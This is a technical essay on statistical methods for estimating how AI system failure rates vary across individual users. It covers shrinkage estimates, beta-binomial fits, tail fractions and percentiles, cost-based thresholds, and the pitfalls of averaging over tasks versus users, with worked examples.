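A category's failure rate can hide differences between tasks, just as an overall average can. Suppose a system fails 41% of questions about foreign refunds, which make up a tenth of the billing questions in the test, and 1% of the other billing questions. Its failure rate for billing is then 5%, and a customer who asks only about foreign refunds would get that estimate. The error also makes users look more alike than they are, because everyone who asks only billing questions gets the same figure.

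*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In its economic model, an AI system is reliable near things it has learned and less reliable in the gaps between them. Gans compares the system to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but people crossing the bridge cover 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres. An evaluator who weighted each span equally would understate the risk. Doubling the number of supports halves every span, but people still cover 80% of the distance on the longer ones. The model illustrates a mechanism and doesn't measure how uneven any real system is.

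Finer categories help, but each then has fewer tests. A developer could split 2,000 test tasks into 20 categories of 100 or 200 categories of 10. A category with a true failure rate of 10% has a 35% chance of showing no failures in 10 tests.

*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) does without categories. It weights each test prompt separately, using estimates of how likely the prompt would be in the existing test and in the new use, and applies this to coding tasks. The hazard is that a few prompts can end up with nearly all the weight. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 test prompts resemble what a user mostly asks, and those 10 receive 90% of the weight. The effective sample size is

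(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

which comes to about 12. The estimate is roughly as uncertain as one from 12 tests, although the developer ran 1,000. Zhao recommends checking for this.

Weighting cannot supply results for tasks that nobody tested. If 15% of a user's requests are in an untested language, and the system fails on 10% of the rest, p_u could be anywhere from 8.5% to 23.5%. An analyst should report that range or test the missing language, instead of assuming that its failure rate is similar to that of the others.

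Zhao also proposes judging a task mix by whether it helps predict later outcomes. A developer could do this for users with long histories by comparing their predicted failure rates with their actual ones. If users with the same predicted rate have actual rates that differ by more than chance would explain, the task categories omit something that affects failure. The gap in ChatBench between a model's accuracy alone and its accuracy with users suggests that such differences could be common.

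### Checking one user's data without labels

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini et al., 2025) tests whether a classifier, which chooses one label from a fixed list, is less accurate on one user's data than on the developer's test set by more than a chosen margin m. The test requires neither task categories nor correct answers for the user's data.

The filter uses signals in a classifier's outputs that hint at whether a prediction is right, such as the probability it gives its top choice and that choice's lead over the runner-up. Pouget and colleagues use 12 of these signals. They train a simple statistical model on a separate set of labelled examples to turn the signals into a probability that each prediction is correct. They then average these probabilities over the user's data and over the test set, and compare the averages.

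The comparison is a non-inferiority test, which starts by assuming that accuracy on the user's data is worse by more than m. If the data are strong enough to reject that assumption, the filter outputs "suitable". Otherwise it outputs "inconclusive", which can mean either that the classifier is unsuitable or that the user supplied too little data.

Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on satellite images, microscope images of cells and online comments. With m set to zero, its output was correct in 82% to 100% of experiments, depending on the data. When accuracy was lower on the user's data, the filter wrongly labeled the classifier suitable at most about 3% of the time. In about 8,400 of the nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images, accuracy was more than 3 percentage points lower, and the filter labeled the classifier suitable in none of those 8,400.

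The "users" in these experiments were slices of a dataset, such as satellite images from one region or year. Accuracy can differ a great deal between such slices. The classifier was right on 59.6% of the later images from Oceania but only 33.5% of those from Africa. The smallest satellite slice had 666 images. An organisation could supply that many cases, but most individuals couldn't.

The filter also depends on several assumptions. The user's inputs may differ from the developer's, but the correct label for a given input must be the same for both, which rules out users with different standards. The data must be representative, and nobody can be trying to fool the filter. Most importantly, the estimated probabilities of being correct must be accurate on the user's data, which nobody can guarantee without labels. On the satellite images, the filter often overestimated accuracy for the user's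 slice.

Pouget and colleagues suggest labelling a small sample from the user and adjusting the margin:

adjusted margin = m + (overestimate on the test set) − (overestimate on the user's data)

If the filter is accurate on the test set but overestimates the user's accuracy by 4 points, a 5-point margin shrinks to 1 point. The main experiments did not include this correction.

A language model that writes free text would need new signals, because there is no fixed list of labels to compare. Even for a classifier, the verdict is relative to the test set and doesn't give p_u. The satellite classifier was wrong on roughly 40% of ordinary test images, so a user for whom it is "suitable" could still see it fail that often.

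## Estimating the spread across users from few observations each

Task-mix weighting misses any difference between users that doesn't show in their tasks or wording. Such a difference would show in users' own results, but observed failure rates also vary by chance, especially when each user has only a few occasions. An analyst who treats a histogram of these rates as the distribution of users' true failure rates will mistake chance variation for real differences.

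Suppose every user has p_u = 10% and ten occasions. Chance alone produces these results:

| Failures in ten occasions | Share of users |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| One | 39% |
| Two | 19% |
| Three or more | 7% |

Every user in this example has the same true failure rate, 10%, so the observed rates differ only by chance. With ten occasions per user, about a third of users see no failures and 7% see at least three. Interviewing that 7% to find out what they have in common wouldn't explain their higher observed rates. Recruiting more users would make the histogram smoother but no less misleading. Observing each user on more occasions would reduce the spread. The standard deviation of the observed rates falls from 9.5 percentage points with ten occasions to 3 points with 100.

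### What a few occasions can reveal

With one occasion per user, an analyst can estimate only the average failure rate. A second occasion reveals the variance. If occasions are independent, a user has two failures out of two with probability p_u², so the share of users with two failures estimates the mean of p_u², and

Var(p_u) = mean of p_u² − (mean of p_u)²

With two observations per user and an average failure rate of 10%, about 1% of users would have two failures if all users had the same failure rate, and 10% would if the system always failed the same tenth of users.

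Each further occasion adds one more average of this kind: the mean of p_u³, then of p_u⁴, and so on. Statisticians call these averages moments. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, estimate them from t occasions per user as follows:

estimated mean of p_u^j = average over users of C(k_u, j) / C(t, j)

Here C(t, j) is the number of ways to choose j occasions from t. For a user with three failures in ten occasions, 3 of the 45 possible pairs consist of two failures, so this user contributes 0.067 to the estimated mean of p_u². Squaring the observed rate would give 0.09, but squaring overestimates p_u² on average because it includes chance variation.

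With t occasions per user, the data contain the first t moments and nothing more. These three user distributions have the same first two:

| User distribution | Users with p_u above 25% | Users with two failures in two occasions | Users with three failures in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of users at 0%, 50% at 20% | 0% | 2% | 0.40% |
| 80% at 5%, 20% at 30% | 20% | 2% | 0.55% |
| 98.8% at 8.9%, 1.2% at 100% | 1.2% | 2% | 1.29% |

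An analyst cannot determine which of these is correct from two occasions per user, however many users there are. A third occasion per user makes it possible in principle, but distinguishing the first from the second would take around 10,000 users.

Even if users are assumed to fall into a few types, the analyst still needs several occasions per user. With G types, the analyst has to estimate G failure rates and G − 1 shares, or 2G − 1 numbers, and therefore needs at least 2G − 1 occasions per user. That is three occasions for two types and five for three types. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) credits Teicher with proving in 1961 that 2G − 1 occasions are also sufficient.

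Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, show how much this can matter for AI systems. They study models that attempt each task many times, and ask what share of tasks would remain unsolved after k attempts. If we replace tasks with users and successes with failures, the same formula gives the share of users who have yet to meet a failure after k occasions:

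mean of (1 − p_u)^k

Singh and Singh used public data with 10,000 attempts per task to calculate how precisely 16 attempts per task, with unlimited tasks, could determine the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. For one model on a set of mathematics problems, that share was 3.1%, and the 16-attempt data were compatible with anything from 0.003% to 7.6%. With 64 attempts per task, the range narrowed to 3.1–3.2%.

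### A beta-binomial estimate

With few observations per user, analysts often assume a shape for the distribution of failure rates across users. They usually choose a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, a and b. The model is called beta-binomial because it combines this distribution with binomial chance variation in each user's count of failures.

Suppose each user has ten occasions, the average failure rate m is 0.10, and the variance of the observed rates is 0.018. That variance includes both real differences and noise:

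observed variance = Var(p_u) + mean of p_u(1 − p_u) / t

Solving for the real differences gives

Var(p_u) = [t × observed variance − m(1 − m)] / (t − 1) = (0.18 − 0.09) / 9 = 0.010

The true failure rates therefore have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, compared with 13.4 for the observed rates. If all users had the same true rate, the observed variance would have been about 0.009.

The mean and variance determine the two parameters:

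a + b = m(1 − m) / Var(p_u) − 1 = 8

a = 0.10 × 8 = 0.8, and b = 7.2

Under this Beta(0.8, 7.2) distribution, about 5% of users have a failure probability above 30%, and about a quarter are below 2.5%.

The fitted distribution also improves the estimate for each person:

estimate of p_u = (k_u + a) / (n_u + a + b)

The formula adds eight imaginary occasions with 0.8 failures to each user's record. A user with three failures in ten therefore gets 3.8 / 18, or 21%, and a user with none in ten gets 0.8 / 18, or 4.4%. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it moves each estimate towards the average. HIP-LLM uses a similar method for kinds of task with few tests.

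Shrinkage changes the rates of users with short histories the most. A user with two failures in two occasions has an observed rate of 100% and an estimated rate of 28%, while a user with 20 failures in 50 occasions has an observed rate of 40% and an estimated rate of 36%. Ranking by observed rate would put the first user at the top of the list of people who need help, but ranking by estimated rate puts the second user above the first.

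The weight on a user's own record is n_u / (n_u + a + b), which is 0.2 for two occasions and 0.86 for 50. *The Geometry of Informativeness* (Lee, 2026) interprets such weights as reliabilities, meaning the share of the variation in an estimate that reflects real differences. Lee studies education trials run at many schools and shows that two trials with the same average informativeness can differ in how well they measure individual schools. The same problem arises in a log where a few users have hundreds of occasions and most have two, so the spread of the weights is worth reporting along with their average.

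When users have different numbers of occasions, analysts usually choose a and b by maximum likelihood, taking the values that make the observed counts most probable. The basic model still assumes that heavy and light users have the same distribution of failure probabilities. If they don't, the analyst should fit the two groups separately or include usage in the model.

Estimating the variance precisely requires many users. In the example above, the 95% range for Var(p_u) would be roughly 0.008 to 0.012 with 1,000 users, but 0.003 to 0.017 with 100. In small samples the estimate can be negative, and analysts then set it to zero. Such a zero means only that they could not detect differences between users.

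### When the beta shape is wrong

A two-parameter distribution such as the beta can't describe a small group of users whose failure probability is very different from everyone else's. Suppose a system fails 2% of the time for 98% of its users and every time for the other 2%. A beta distribution with the same mean and variance puts 9% of users above a failure probability of 10%, when the true share is 2%. It also puts 83% of users below a failure probability of 1%, when the true share is zero.

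The analyst could detect this from the counts. With ten occasions each, the beta-binomial model predicts that 0.4% of users will have ten failures, but the analyst would see 2%. Comparing predicted and observed counts takes a few minutes and should accompany any beta-binomial estimate, but it can't detect errors that affect only longer histories. In Singh and Singh's data, one task in a set of school mathematics problems was far harder than the rest, and the beta-binomial forecast of the share unsolved after 1,000 attempts was more than 85 times too low. For three other combinations of model and benchmark, the forecasts were somewhat too high.

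The alternative is to assume no shape. Tian and colleagues estimate the first t moments with the formula above, then search a fine grid of failure probabilities between 0 and 1 for the distribution whose moments come closest. They measure error by the earth mover's distance, which is the average number of percentage points by which users' rates would have to move to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. With N users, their method guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

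error ≤ π / t + 3^t × t × √[3 ln(2t / δ) / N]

In practice, this formula gives a weak guarantee. With ten occasions per user, the first term is 31 percentage points, and the second becomes small only with hundreds of trillions of users. The formula is still useful for showing how the error shrinks as t, the number of occasions per user, grows. With enough users, the error falls in proportion to 1/t, while the error of the raw histogram falls only in proportion to 1/√t. Tian and colleagues also prove that for any method, however many users it has, some distribution produces an average error above 1/(4t), which is 2.5 percentage points with ten occasions.

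The method does much better in practice than its guarantee suggests. Tian and colleagues took 25,156 airline flights, each with at least 50 records, and estimated how the chance of leaving at least 15 minutes late varied between them. With only six or ten records per flight, the estimates closely matched the distribution from the full data. They also estimated how the chance that a puppy is male varied across about 8,000 litters of dogs. A histogram of the observed proportions would have shown wide variation, but the method's estimate was indistinguishable from a 50% chance in every litter.

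Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, analyse a different approach to a problem that the psychologist Frederic Lord studied in the 1960s, when he wanted to know how ability varied among people who had each answered a few test questions. Out of all possible distributions, maximum likelihood picks one that makes the observed counts most probable. It needs no tuning, and its error shrinks at the best possible rate over a wider range of conditions:

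| Method | How the error shrinks with enough users |
|---|---|
| Raw histogram | 1/√t |
| Matching moments | 1/t while t is small compared with log N; fails for larger t because the high moments are too noisy |
| Maximum likelihood, any shape | 1/t while t is small compared with log N, then 1/√(t log N) |

The logarithm of 10,000 is about 9, so maximum likelihood would work better than moments for a service with that many users and dozens of occasions each. The theory doesn't specify the constants, so 9 is only an approximate boundary. In the example where 2% of users always have failures, maximum likelihood would need only several thousand users with ten occasions each to assign close to 2% of users a failure rate at or near 100%.

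The beta model is usually the better choice with a few hundred users, or only two or three occasions per user, if its predicted counts fit the observed ones, because it has just two parameters to estimate. With thousands of users and a possible minority for whom the system hardly works, it is safer not to assume a shape for the distribution. Vinayak and colleagues note that several distributions can fit the counts equally well. The software typically returns one made up of a few spikes, and it would be a mistake to treat each spike as a real type of user.

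### Changes after an update

A related method estimates how individual users' failure probabilities change, for instance when a developer replaces the underlying model. Comparing the distributions across users before and after can miss these changes. *Optimal Estimation of Change in a Population of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and Kakade, 2019) gives an example in which half the population starts at 25% and half at 75%, and the two halves then swap. The distribution stays the same, but everyone's probability changes by 50 percentage points.

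To find such changes, the analyst needs occasions from the same people before and after the update. The method uses maximum likelihood to estimate the joint distribution of users' failure probabilities before and after the update, then adds up the users at each size of change. Its error shrinks at the rates given in the table. In the worst case, estimating only the average size of the change is no easier than estimating the whole joint distribution.

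### Why individual estimates understate the spread

Shrinkage gives better estimates for individuals, so it may seem natural to plot a histogram of the shrunken estimates. This makes users look too much alike, as *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (2026) warns in a study of effects at many sites. For the population with ten occasions each and a true distribution of Beta(0.8, 7.2), the figures are:

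| | Standard deviation | Users at 30% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rates | 13.4 points | 13% |
| True failure probabilities | 10 points | 5% |
| Shrunken estimates | 7.5 points | 3% |

A histogram of the shrunken estimates leaves out the differences between users with the same record, because each estimate is an average over the values that p_u could plausibly have. Among users with three failures in ten, some have a p_u of 10% and others 35%, but all of them get an estimate of 21%. If users with a failure probability above 30% counted as badly served, the observed rates would give more than twice the true number of such users, and the shrunken estimates about half.

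Constrained Bayes estimation, which Louis introduced in 1984 and Ghosh generalised in 1992, stretches the shrunken estimates away from their average until they have the right variance. In the example, the stretching factor is 10 / 7.5, or about 1.34. The estimate for the user with three failures rises from 21% to 25%, and the estimate for the user with none falls from 4.4% to 2.6%. The share of users with estimates of 30% or more becomes 6%.

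This correction matches only the mean and the variance. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) cautions that the result can be a poor approximation when the true distribution is heavily skewed. Failure probabilities often will be, with many users near zero and a few far above. In the example, no user's stretched estimate is below 2.6%, although a quarter of users have true failure probabilities below that.

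It is simpler to use different estimates for different questions. The shrunken estimate is best for the chance that a particular user's next occasion fails. The share of users above some level should come from the fitted distribution rather than the individual estimates. Lee treats ranking as a third task, because when some estimates are much less precise than others, their order may not be the best guess at the order of the true values. Lee describes one compromise, the triple-goal estimate, which involves ranking the users first and then assigning them values from the estimated distribution in that order.

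### Putting intervals on the distribution

With a beta-binomial model, an analyst can use resampling to get a 95% interval for a quantity such as the share of users whose failure rate exceeds 30%. The analyst draws users at random with replacement, keeps all the occasions for each user drawn, refits the model, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting estimates form the interval. It accounts for chance in which users were sampled and in their outcomes, but is reliable only if failure rates across users follow a beta distribution.

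*Exact confidence intervals for the mixing distribution from binomial mixture distribution samples* (Basu, Brill and Yekutieli, 2023) removes that assumption. Suppose we want an upper limit on the failure rate that 40% of users fall below. To test whether it could be as high as 70%, the method considers the distribution that would make this hardest to rule out, in which 40% of users have a p_u of zero and the other 60% have a p_u of exactly 70%. If the data contain more low failure counts than even this distribution could plausibly produce, the method rejects 70% and tries lower values until it reaches one it can't reject, which is the upper limit.

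The price is a much wider interval. In a simulation with 80 users and 20 occasions each, the true level was 43%. Someone who knew every user's p_u exactly could have set the upper 95% limit at 47%, but the limit from the observed counts was 63% with the best settings Basu and colleagues tried. Adding users would hardly have helped:

| Occasions per user, with unlimited users | Lowest upper limit the method can reliably reach |
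|---|---|
| 20 | 60.7% |
| 200 | 51.1% |
| 1,000 | 47.3% |

Basu and colleagues leave open whether another method could do better without assuming a shape for the distribution. They provide their own method as a free package, mcleod, for the statistical language R.

They also applied it to 844 surgery patients whose doctors had tested varying numbers of lymph nodes for cancer. The 90% interval for the share of patients with no cancer in these nodes ran from 0 to 42%. It starts at zero because finding no cancer in the tested nodes never rules out a small underlying rate. Similarly, short histories can put an upper bound on the share of users whose p_u is exactly zero, but can't prove that there are any.

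### When occasions are not independent

All these methods assume that a user's occasions are independent once we know p_u. A user's tasks can vary in difficulty, as long as an easy or hard task today doesn't make a similar one more likely tomorrow. But people often return to the same project several times in an afternoon, so their failures can cluster.

The damage can be severe because clustered failures look like differences between users. Suppose everyone has p_u = 10% and ten occasions, in two sessions of five, and that a session either fails throughout or succeeds throughout. About 81% of users then have an observed rate of 0%, 18% have 50%, and 1% have 100%. The observed variance is 0.045, and the beta-binomial formula converts it to

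Var(p_u) = (0.45 − 0.09) / 9 = 0.04

The analyst would report a standard deviation of 20 points between users who are in fact identical, because each user's ten records contain only two independent pieces of information.

One remedy is to pair occasions only across sessions. If we choose one occasion from each of a user's two sessions, both fail with probability p_u². In the example, both occasions would fail in 1% of such pairs, which equals 0.10², so the estimated variance is correctly zero. An analyst can check for clustering by comparing how often both occasions fail in neighbouring pairs and in pairs weeks apart. If neighbouring pairs fail together much more often, the pairs weeks apart give the more trustworthy estimate of lasting differences between users.

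Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, make the same independence assumption about employers. They use experiments in which researchers sent each job advertisement a few fictitious applications, often four, with randomly assigned names that suggested the applicant was Black or white. An employer who called back the first good applicant and ignored the rest would violate independence. They tested for such patterns and concluded that independence was a good approximation. It probably holds better for employers reading separate applications than for a person in a long conversation with an AI system.

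When users leave after failures, the binomial formula that these methods use also no longer holds, so the analyst has to either model the departures or use only a fixed number of early occasions that nearly every user completed.

### Rare failures and what pooling can add

If a user has had no failures, how many occasions would show that p_u is low? To put p_u below 1% with 95% confidence, the number of occasions, n, must be large enough that a user with p_u = 1% would have no more than a 5% chance of such a clean record:

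0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The user therefore needs 299 occasions without a failure for a limit of 1%. The number is 29 for a limit of 10%, 59 for 5%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. If one failure occurs, the 1% limit requires 473 occasions. Even a user whose p_u is 0.5% has just a 22% chance of completing 299 occasions without a failure. At one occasion a day, the test would take about ten months, and the developer would probably change the model in that time.

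The usual formula for a standard error hides this problem because it gives exactly zero when a user has had no failures, whether that user has had three occasions or 3,000. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this does not mean the true probability of failure is zero.

Pooling data from many users can help with individuals, as Kline and Walters demonstrate. Suppose an employer calls back two of four applicants, both of them white. If race made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in six, which is weak evidence by itself. In one experiment, however, at most 56% of the employers who made two callbacks could have been ignoring race, and 34% of those with two callbacks called only the white applicants. The probability that such an employer ignores race is therefore at most

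(1/6 × 0.56) / 0.34 = 27%

Evidence from other employers makes the case against this one much stronger, but most individual employers remain hard to classify. In a model that Kline and Walters fitted to a later experiment, about 17% of employers discriminated. With ten applications per job, a cautious rule would correctly flag only 7–10% of the employers that discriminate and wrongly flag fewer than 0.2% of the others.

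The same thing happens with rare AI failures. Suppose 10,000 people use a system 30 times each, and the failure rate p_u is 0.1% for 9,900 of them and 2% for the other 100. About 16 people will have two or more failures, compared with six if everyone had the same average rate, so the analyst has good evidence that users differ. About 12 of those 16 belong to the 2% group. But about 55 others in that group have no failures, and their records are identical to those of the roughly 9,600 users in the 0.1% group who also have none.

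If a user has had no failures on 30 occasions, that record alone is only enough to conclude with 95% confidence that p_u is below 9.5%. An analyst who knew the population would put the chance that p_u is 0.1% at 99.4%. Nearly all of that confidence comes from other people's data, since the figure was already 99% before the user had done anything. It also depends on treating this user as a random member of the population. If the user works in a language that hardly anyone else in the data uses, other people's results are weak evidence about them, and pooling would pull their estimate towards an average that may not apply. A provider who has to promise this user a failure rate below 1% still needs about 300 results without a failure on tasks like the user's own.

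## Summarising the distribution with thresholds and percentiles

An estimate of the full distribution of per-user failure rates gives most readers more detail than they can use. Someone choosing between two vendors wants a few numbers that describe the users with the highest rates.

### Tail fraction, user percentile and worst-user mean

The tail fraction is the share of users whose failure probability exceeds a chosen level x, the failure threshold:

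T(x) = (number of users with p_u > x) / N = 1 − F(x)

The user percentile works the other way round. Line users up from worst to best and skip the worst share s of them. The failure probability of the next user in line is

Q(s) = the lowest x for which T(x) ≤ s

Both numbers come from the same cumulative curve F. The tail fraction T converts a failure probability into a share of users, and the user percentile Q does the reverse. "No more than 10% of users have a failure probability above 5%" can therefore be written as T(5%) ≤ 10% or as Q(10%) ≤ 5%. Authors call the user at Q(10%) the 10th-percentile user if they rank users by accuracy, or the 90th if they rank by failure probability.

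The worst-user mean is the average failure probability among the worst share s:

M(s) = (sum of p_u over the worst s × N users) / (s × N)

Suppose 90% of users have a failure probability of 1%, another 5% have a probability of 6%, and the remaining 5% have a probability of 41%. Then T(5%) is 10%, Q(5%) is 6%, and M(10%) is 23.5%. If the system always failed the 41% group instead, T(5%) and Q(5%) would stay the same, but M(10%) would rise to 53%.

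In finance, Q is called value at risk and M is called conditional value at risk. *Algorithmic Social Intervention* (2018) explains that conditional value at risk is more popular, partly because it accounts for the whole tail. *Safe Collaborative Filtering* (2023) applies it to recommender systems, training them to reduce the average risk for the least satisfied users, whose departure can threaten a business.

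### A threshold can reverse the ranking

Systems C and D are milder versions of the two systems at the start. In C, every user has a 3% failure probability. In D, 95% of users have a 1% failure probability and the other 5% have a 41% failure probability.

| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| User-weighted average | 3% | 3% |
| Users above a 5% threshold | 0% | 5% |
| Users above a 2% threshold | 100% | 5% |
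| User percentile after skipping the worst 10% | 3% | 1% |
| User percentile after skipping the worst 1% | 3% | 41% |
| Mean of the worst 10% | 3% | 21% |

The ranking of C and D depends on the threshold. C is better at 5% and D is better at 2%. The ranking also depends on the percentile, since D looks better at the 90th percentile and far worse at the 99th. A vendor who could pick the threshold after seeing the results could make either system look better.

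Such reversals occur in real measurements too. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) compares two programs that run language models, Sarathi-Serve and vLLM, by how long requests wait. Sarathi-Serve has shorter waits than vLLM at the 99th percentile but longer ones around the 90th. The paper recommends showing the full distribution, or at least several percentiles.

The worst-user mean can't reverse the order of C and D. It is never below the overall average, and it equals the average when everyone has the same failure probability, as in C, so C has the lowest possible value whatever share of users is counted as the worst. But the worst-user mean combines how many users fare badly with how badly they fare. The mean for D's worst 5% is 41%, and it would also be 41% if the system always failed 2.05% of users and never failed anyone else.

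All these figures assume that we know each p_u. With 20 occasions per user, about 12% of C's users and 6.6% of D's would have *observed* failure rates above 5%. D would look better than C in the raw data at the 5% threshold, even though C is better there, unless the analyst takes the tail fraction from a fitted distribution.

### The 10th-percentile reviewer in Amazon-WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) contains an early example of a per-user percentile in machine learning. It is a collection of ten datasets for testing models on data unlike their training data. In one of them, Amazon-WILDS, a model reads a product review and predicts its star rating from 1 to 5. The "users" are the reviewers, and the test set contains 1,334 reviewers whom the model did not see in training. The main score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Koh and colleagues took this practice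 from federated learning, in which a model learns from data spread across many people's devices.

Each reviewer contributes at least 75 reviews, so that per-reviewer accuracy is reasonably reliable. A small language model with standard training averaged 71.9% accuracy, but its accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%, with a 10th percentile of 53.8%.

Chance appears to explain only a small part of that spread. Koh and colleagues calculated that if the model had the same 71.9% chance of being right for every reviewer, the 10th percentile would be 65.4%. The observed figure is 53.8%, so the model's accuracy really does differ between reviewers. A rough calculation with normal distributions suggests that removing the chance variation would raise the observed figure only to about 55%. Chance is a minor issue here because there are 75 occasions per person, but few AI services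 have that many judged occasions for a typical user.

The comparison doesn't show why accuracy differs between reviewers. Koh and colleagues point out that some people may write reviews that reveal little about their rating, in which case no model could predict those ratings well. Four alternative training methods, three of them designed for data that vary between groups, all had lower 10th-percentile accuracy than standard training.

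Progress since then has been slow. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that the best 10th-percentile accuracy on the public leaderboard was 54.7%, compared with 54.2% for standard training. One review out of 75 equals 1.3 points, so the improvement is less than half a review. The paper's own method gives the model 20 other reviews by the same person, because people with similar opinions can give different numbers of stars. With a newer model, this raised the 10th percentile from 55.1% to 56.4% and the average from 72.2% to 73.4%. The 10th-percentile gain is about one review, and both 10th-percentile figures have a reported uncertainty of 0.8 points.

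Some newer benchmarks also show results below the average. *GISTBench* (2026) tests how well language models infer people's interests, and plots a score for every user. Even the best models score below 0.5 on precision for many users, which the median does not show. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests 20 chat assistants on coding tasks with several types of simulated user. The average score for meeting the user's needs, across 19 of the assistants, was 96.5 out of 100 for a professional who gives detailed instructions and 84.1 for a learner who wants to see examples first. These scores cover only 43% of the planned conversations, so the missing ones could change which type of user fares worst.

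Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) report a larger gap in *PAFO* (this is a different Zhao from the one who wrote the paper on user-specific reliability). They study reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. On one dataset, a standard model was right 83.2% of the time on average, but only 56.7% of the time for the 15% of users with the rarest preferences. The researchers picked this group by its preferences, not its results, so 56.7% is an upper limit on the worst-user mean. The 15% of users with the lowest accuracy must average 56.7% or less, since no other group of that size can average lower. Choosing the group in advance also avoids mistaking unlucky users for badly served ones.

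### Choosing a threshold from the cost of failure

A sensible threshold is the failure probability at which a user would be just as well off without the system. The economic model of Gans, the source of the earlier bridge example, provides a way to calculate it. Let B be the value of a correct answer, B₀ the value of the user's alternative, such as doing the task by hand, and c the cost of error. The user gains on average from relying on the system if

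B − B₀ − c × error ≥ 0

which is the same as

error ≤ q, where q = (B − B₀) / c

Gans measures error as the squared distance from the right answer, averaged over the possibilities. When an occasion either succeeds or fails, we can replace this error with p_u and let c be the difference in value between a success and a failure.

Suppose a correct answer is worth $10 to the user, and doing the work by hand would be worth $8 after allowing for the extra time. If a failure leaves the user $40 worse off than a success, the threshold is 2 / 40, or 5%. If it leaves the user $100 worse off, the threshold is 2%. These are the two thresholds that reversed the ranking of C and D, and the average gain per occasion shows what lies behind the reversal:

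| | Failure costs $40 | Failure costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Every user of C | +$0.80 | −$1.00 |
| 95% of D's users | +$1.60 | +$1.00 |
| The other 5% of D's users | −$14.40 | −$39.00 |

Averaged over all users, C and D are equally good in the first column and equally bad in the second. If each failure costs $100, C isn't worth using for anyone, but D is worth using for 95% of its users, provided the other 5% can find out that they are in that group and stop using it.

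Gans analyses the same problem for tasks. A "blind" user has to rely on the system for everything or nothing, while a "calibrated" one can see where it is reliable and use it only there. The difference in value between them depends on how much of the distribution lies beyond q and on how far beyond it goes. Applied to users, this gives another useful summary, the average excess:

average excess = mean of max(p_u − q, 0)

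For D with a 5% threshold, it is 0.05 × 36 points, or 1.8 points. At $40 per failure, that is 72 cents per occasion, which is how much the average gain would rise if D's badly served users stopped using D.

The harm a failure does depends heavily on whether anyone catches it. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* distinguishes coding assistants, whose output a person reviews, from agents that serve customers or manage databases by themselves. It describes a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures as unacceptable for those agents. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a "failure budget", a maximum number of weighted failures per 1,000 requests, for each use of a model. A system that helps decide who gets credit would have a different budget from an internal search tool, even if both run on the same model.

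The formula can mislead when users have different alternatives. For someone who can't do the work by hand, B₀ might be zero, and with a $40 failure cost the threshold would rise to 25%. It may be rational for that person to keep using a system that fails 20% of the time, but a report that used personal thresholds would count the people with the fewest options as well served. Using the same threshold for everyone, based on typical costs, avoids this, and personal thresholds can go in a second table.

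### Several successes in a row

A failure probability of 3% sounds small, and some readers will find it easier to picture the chance of having no failures over several occasions. If occasions are independent, the average of this chance over users is the mean of (1 − p_u)^k, as in the previous section. For ten occasions, it is 74% for system C and 86% for system D. D does better because most of its users rarely have a failure, although the worst-served 5% have only a 0.5% chance of ten successes. Like the overall average, this figure can look good even when a minority of users have failures very often, so it can't replace the tail fraction.

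Developers of AI agents often report a similar-looking number called pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced. It is the chance that k attempts at the *same task* all succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

One way to estimate the chance that k attempts all succeed is to take the share of all possible sets of k recorded attempts that contain no failure. For nine successes in ten attempts and k = 5, this gives 126 / 252, or 50%. Raising the success rate to the fifth power gives 59%. Milletarì and Kundu show that this simpler method is too optimistic on average, because chance errors in the success rate don't cancel out when it is raised to a power. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran 507 business tasks 20 times each, includes both formulas, so it is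 worth checking which one a published figure uses.

Averages over tasks and over users can differ widely. Suppose people bring ten kinds of task equally often, and an agent always succeeds at nine of them and always fails at the tenth. Its pass^10, averaged over tasks, is 90%. But a user who brings a random mix of tasks has a 10% chance of failure on each one, and so a 0.9^10 = 35% chance of ten successes in a row. If everyone uses the agent this way, the average over users is 35%.

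Now suppose each user does only one kind of task, with a tenth of the users on each. Nine-tenths of them never see a failure and the rest see one every time, so the average chance of completing ten tasks without a failure is 90%, the same as pass^10. So pass^k describes users' experience well only if each user keeps repeating one task and the benchmark weights the tasks as the population does. For users who do varied tasks, it overstates the chance of avoiding failures.

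*Bank-World* (2026), which gave agents 25 banking tasks eight times each, notes that pass^k is the probability that k new attempts all succeed only if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. A tester can come close to these conditions by resetting everything between attempts. But a user's attempts share projects, stored memories and outages, so a forecast for real use should be checked against runs that users have actually had.

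### "At least 95% of users, with 95% confidence"

A report might claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of users have failure rates below the threshold. The confidence level means that if fewer than 95% of users were below the threshold, the test would wrongly support the claim at most 5% of the time.

A threshold or percentile for per-user failure rates is a stronger kind of claim than a limit on the average. In an illustrative criterion from Zhao, a customer-support service is acceptable if the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5%. That limit applies to the customers as a group, so a service that always failed 2% of them could still meet it.

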